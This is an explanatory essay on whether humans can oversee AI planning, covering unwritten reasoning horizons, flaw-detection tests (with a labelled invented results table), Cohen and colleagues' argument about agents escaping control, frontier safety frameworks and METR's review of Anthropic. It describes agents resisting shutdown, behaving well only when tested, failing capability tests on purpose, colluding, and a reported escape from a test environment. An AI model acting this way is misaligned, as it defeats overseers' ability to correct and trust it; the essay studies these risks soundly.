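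More recent work has begun to address sequences of actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes oversight methods for such settings as relatively underexplored. In its method, several overseers score a proposed action and a baseline action, and the differences are added up to give a penalty. If three overseers give a proposed booking 7, 5 and 8 and the baseline 6, 5 and 4, the penalty is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. A high penalty means the action departs far from the baseline, but it doesn't show whether the overseers can foresee where a long series of low-penalty actions will lead.

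### How much thinking leaves no readable trace?

A reviewer who can't judge a plan from its steps can try reading the reasoning behind it. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. The CoT helps reviewers only if it contains the important reasoning. Researchers can estimate how much could be missing by measuring the model's *horizon without written reasoning*, which is its 50% time horizon when it has to answer immediately.

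*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test from September 2026, using 37 benchmarks. For 31 of them, the answer is so short that the model can give it as a single token. The instructions told GPT-6 Astra not to plan, check or use scratch space, and the records show that it produced no hidden reasoning text either. It got at least 98% of the answers right on ten of the benchmarks, which made its horizon hard to estimate. Three ways of treating the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave very different results:

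| Tasks included | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All the real benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no clear upper limit |
| Real benchmarks that Astra hadn't saturated | 9 minutes | Not reported |
| All the real benchmarks plus ten imaginary ones | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

The imaginary benchmarks contain tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and the calculation assumes that Astra would fail all of them. A commenter objected that the curve fitted to the real data predicts otherwise. The reply was that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes, so it would be surprising if it could do a 32-hour task without writing anything down. That seems reasonable, but it means much of the drop from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes comes from an assumption. Changing the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks moves the central estimate between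 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

Overall, the post puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. AISI's estimate, based only on maths, is 30 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, though its interval extended to 62 minutes. The earlier study that introduced the benchmarks had a median forecast of 7 minutes by 2028, which Astra has probably passed more than a year early. These figures are for the September model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

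Astra's horizon was much shorter on the puzzles that most resemble planning. It got 78% of chess puzzles right, up from 34% for GPT-5.5, but its horizon on them was about a minute. On the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi that psychologists use to test planning, it got 70% right and had a horizon of about 17 seconds. The overall 80% horizon was about a minute and a half. So Astra can do a lot of mathematics without writing anything down, but there is little evidence that it can work out a long plan that way.

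Even brief unwritten thinking could matter. One commenter pointed out that four minutes is long enough for a person to decide on an aim and think of some first steps, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too short for real long-term planning if AI companies were at least moderately competent. The test can't settle the disagreement, because it measures what a model can do when told not to write, and a model working on a real plan may write down most of its reasoning. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer would understand the reasoning that a model writes down.

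### Planting flaws in plans of different lengths

The most direct test of the second threshold is to give people plans with known flaws and record how often they notice them. None of the experiments above does this. Using plans of different lengths would show how long a plan can get before people can no longer check it.

For the office move, testers could collect plans of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps that had worked in a simulator or in practice. They would add one serious flaw to half of them and confirm that it made the plan fail. Relocation managers would then approve or reject each plan without knowing which were flawed. In one version of the test, they would get two hours for any plan. In another, they would get four minutes per step, or about 67 hours for the longest plans. These results are invented:

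| Steps in the plan | Flawed plans rejected, 2 hours | Sound plans rejected, 2 hours | Flawed plans rejected, 4 minutes per step | Sound plans rejected, 4 minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 80% | 15% | 88% | 10% |
| 300 | 55% | 20% | 80% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 30% | 60% | 20% |

The false rejections matter because a reviewer could catch every flaw by rejecting every plan. One can score reviewers by subtracting the percentage of sound plans they reject from the percentage of flawed plans they reject. Someone who guesses would score zero. When reviewers have two hours, the score falls from 80 points for the shortest plans to 5 for the longest. It passes 50 points at about 170 steps, which one could call the reviewers' *checking horizon*. When they have four minutes per step, the checking horizon is about 620 steps. The extra time helps a great deal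 in this example, but the score still falls as plans get longer, which suggests that long plans contain conflicts that reviewers miss even with the same time per step.

Testers could plot the quality of AI plans against the same plan lengths. If an AI system planned better than relocation managers at 400 steps, the firm could still check its plans with four minutes per step, but not with two hours in total. If the next system did so at 2,000 steps, neither time limit would be long enough.

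False rejections also make reviews less useful when flaws are rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 plans with 300 steps are flawed. Managers with two hours each would reject about three of the flawed plans and 19 sound ones. After enough false alarms, they might reasonably stop taking their own objections seriously.

The test would be affordable if reviews were short. Estimating each rejection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 flawed and 96 sound plans at each length. At two hours per plan, the reviews would take 1,536 hours and cost about $183,000 at Jaffe and Sherburn's rate of $119 an hour. Allowing four minutes per step would raise the cost to about $2.2 million, most of it for the 1,000-step plans. The testers could repeat the study with an AI critic helping the reviewers, or with a debate, to measure how much each method extends the checking horizon.

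The results would depend on the type of flaw. A missing van booking is easier to spot than a decision in step 12 that causes trouble in step 260, so testers should record how far apart the cause and the effect are. They should take realistic flaws from plans that really failed, including AI plans. Even then, the results would apply better to honest mistakes than to flaws an AI system had deliberately hidden.

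Two independent reviewers can help estimate how many real flaws they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in an AI system's plan, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws on the first one's list, so she probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five that neither noticed. This assumes the reviewers have different blind spots. If neither knows any employment law, the plan could contain many more flaws than estimated.

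## Can an advanced planner be tested safely, and who should do it?

Planting flaws in plans shows whether people would notice a bad one, but not what a system would do if it could get rid of the people checking it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can't safely find this out once a system plans well enough, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build such systems. The article appeared in *Science*, and its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

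### The dilemma

The article is about *long-term planning agents* (LTPAs), which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long time horizon. An LTPA doesn't have to plan well or have a harmful goal, so a program that schedules ten years of maintenance for a power grid would qualify. In a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, lead author Michael Cohen says that some LTPAs would be "magnificent", but that researchers don't know how to make them. The ban would cover only LTPAs capable enough to escape human control and take over infrastructure.

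Together, the article and the interview give an argument with five premises:

1. An agent that maximises reward over a long horizon has an incentive to stop people from withholding that reward.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will act on this incentive when it gets a good opportunity.
3. A test that offers a real opportunity is dangerous, because the agent might take it.
4. A test that only pretends to offer an opportunity is uninformative, because a capable agent will notice and behave well.
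5. Nothing else can currently show that such an agent is safe.

The horizon matters to premise 1. For example, an agent earns one unit of reward for each day it runs a firm's deliveries, and each day there is a 1% chance that the managers switch it off permanently. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.999 × 0.99), or 91 units. If nobody could switch it off, the return would be 1,000. Trying to disable the switch therefore raises its expected return if the chance of success is above 9%, even if failure means immediate shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two returns are 9.2 and 10, and the agent would need a 92% chance of success.

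Cohen has proposed a design in which the agent works with one person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. He concedes that this would be inconvenient for some applications. Such an agent could still write a ten-year plan, but its reward would depend on how good the plan looked to the person in the room.

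The weak point of premise 1 is the assumption that a trained system maximises reward. It may instead have learned habits that happened to earn reward in training. Cohen himself described the chatbots of 2024 as hybrids that owed most of their strength to imitating human text, and he thinks pure imitators would be much safer. AI companies have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, so the premise may fit newer systems better, but that doesn't show that any of them maximises reward in this sense.

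Premise 2 depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its abilities. An agent that can pay invoices unsupervised needs less skill to do harm than one whose payments a person must approve. Cohen similarly argues that society could make escape harder or carelessly make it easy. No planning score can therefore mark the point at which every agent becomes "sufficiently capable".

An incident in July 2026 supports premise 3. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an assessment of their hacking skills and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was far short of a takeover, but it shows that a test can harm outsiders even when its designers believe they have contained it.

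Premise 4 is right about agents that pass a test but wrong about agents that fail one. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that an agent would seize control if it could. A safe agent always passes their test. A dangerous agent passes 10% of the time if the test fools it, and always passes if it doesn't. If the test would fool any dangerous agent, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 2%. If it would fool only one in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%. A failure proves in both cases that the agent is dangerous, and the July evaluation did teach OpenAI something about its models.

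Tests of whether a system is *able* to do something dangerous have the opposite weakness. An essay from Planned Obsolescence about such tests, including some on biological weapons, points out that a system that fails is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Capability tests can therefore reassure a developer as long as its systems fail them and aren't failing on purpose. Once the systems pass, the developer has to rely on tests of what they tend to do, and passing those is much weaker evidence of safety than failing a capability test.

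Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that mathematical proof can't, in general, get around premise 5 for an agent that combines a language model with a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but PSPACE-complete, like finding a plan in a puzzle, even given a full description of the agent.

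Like Bylander's result on puzzles, this result concerns the worst case, so a firm could still verify an agent that can only choose between three van bookings. However, Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For instance, one agent might draft payments without being able to send them, while another sends any payment that arrives in the right format. Together they could empty the firm's account, although neither could do so alone.

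### Testing weaker versions first

Besides tests and proofs, developers have evidence from earlier, weaker versions of a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, assumes that general capabilities won't jump suddenly while computing and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, developers can study each version before they build a slightly stronger one, and a dangerous tendency should show up while the system is still too weak to do much harm.

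Records of training and ordinary use add to the evidence from tests. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models, using real-world effects, capability tests, extrapolation and information from the companies. A firm could do something similar before letting an agent run its office move. If the agent had done 3,000 smaller jobs without once exceeding its authority, the true rate of such incidents in jobs of that size would probably be below 0.1%. But an agent that planned far ahead might behave well in all 3,000 because none offered a large enough gain to justify the risk of exceeding its authority.

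The disagreement depends largely on whether agents will be able to recognise tests long before they can escape control. If so, developers will have time to study agents that hide their tendencies but are still weak. If both abilities arrive in the same model, developers will learn little about it from earlier models. Cohen thinks that even hundreds of papers showing that agents can be tricked could be irrelevant to the first agent that isn't fooled.

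Smaller increases in capability between tests would help. If time horizons double every four months, a developer that tests every four months will find that the horizon has doubled since the last test, while one that tests monthly will find an increase of about 19%. Testing step by step seems sound for systems that still fail capability tests. Once systems pass them, Cohen and colleagues have the better argument, because a weaker agent's good behaviour doesn't show what a stronger one would do with a better opportunity.

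### Judging a system by what it takes to build

To avoid the problem of testing a dangerous LTPA, Cohen and colleagues propose strict controls on the resources needed to build one, along with mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating what it would take to produce them. A crude proxy is the amount of computing used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a processor's basic arithmetic steps. He didn't settle on a limit, mentioning powers of ten in both the twenties and the thirties. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, and the rules could be relaxed once researchers knew how to verify safety.

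The main advantage of limiting the resources used to train an agent is that the agent can't evade the limit by behaving well in a test. But the limit will also stop some harmless and useful systems, as Cohen accepts.

The main weakness of a computing limit is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose regulators set the limit at a tenth of the computing a dangerous agent would need today. If the amount needed halves every year, someone could build that agent within the limit after 3.3 years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more ordinary software.

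Some ability also comes after training. *Position* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, argues that limits on training miss agents whose ability comes from computation during use. A better harness also adds ability, as in the household-chores test, but a limit on training compute would treat the model the same with or without it.

The EU already uses a resource threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, drafters of the Act's code of practice say they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, may soon stop working as intended.

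### How existing rules treat planning

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An appendix lists sources of systemic risk that developers should consider, including a model's ability to evade human oversight, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Long-horizon planning is also on the list. The Code sets no score or task length at which either becomes unacceptable, and leaves developers to define their own levels of risk.

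OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to naming the ability. It defines "long-range autonomy" as being able to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack. But it makes this a research category, which has no threshold. A capability must be measurable and meet other criteria to become a tracked category, which has thresholds that trigger safeguards.

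AI self-improvement has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI polled 28 researchers on a similar question. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

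Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to OpenAI moving autonomy down to a research category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argues that autonomy is emerging too quickly to wait for better threat models. His objection is reasonable, since under OpenAI's criteria a capability can stay off the main list just because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI does partially address long-range autonomy. If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, the company requires a report on safeguards meant to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions.

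The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework approaches the problem through "instrumental reasoning", roughly whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. It describes levels of this ability in words, without a numerical cut-off. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research but none specifically for planning.

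| Rule or proposal | How it treats planning | Does it set a measurable threshold for planning? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | As a possible source of systemic risk | No |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | As part of long-range autonomy | No, but self-improvement has one |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Indirectly, through instrumental reasoning | No, only descriptions |
| Anthropic's policy | Indirectly, through its effect on AI research | No |
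| Cohen and colleagues' proposal | As a reason to forbid building the system | Only a proxy, such as training computing |

### METR's study inside Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold shows why it matters who does the measuring. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's report, which relied heavily on unpublished evidence, didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey, for instance, had a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it.

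METR then got much greater access, working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

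METR reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, which weakens the case for thresholds based on training compute. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain. If that means AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

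Several things could make 1.9 too high. Infobae reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The study also measured the general pace of progress, not planning skill. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the staff estimate as very weak evidence, but it is consistent with a doubling. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish everything in about half the time.

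Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could say how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's own team disagreed about some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

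In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers speed up as well. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and it decided what investors could read. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and computing that it uses in its research. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Even so, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report understated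 the acceleration, a criticism that an evaluator eager to please would have avoided.

The study also bears on Anthropic's own threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. Because the threshold is defined as "dramatic", Cotra and Anthropic could both accept the figure of 1.9 and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

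### Evaluators who stay

In September, while METR's study was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. McCandlish says METR's study is separate from this plan but illustrates well why such evaluators are useful.

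The main advantage over a visit is timing. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An evaluator who waited for public releases would have missed them and seen larger differences between successive models. If the company's progress has doubled in speed, evaluators need to test twice as often to keep those differences the same size.

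How much outsiders can rely on embedded evaluators will depend on what the evaluators can publish. If they need the company's approval to describe what they see, the public will have to trust their judgement, as it did with METR's. A regulator could read the full evidence without passing it to competitors, which would address McCandlish's concern about helping other developers. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress obtain METR's unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary.

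Regulators already receive some information this way. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July incident. The Code calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But an incident report arrives after the damage. An embedded evaluator could tell a regulator that a model in training has started to pass capability tests its predecessors failed, while the company can still stop the training run.
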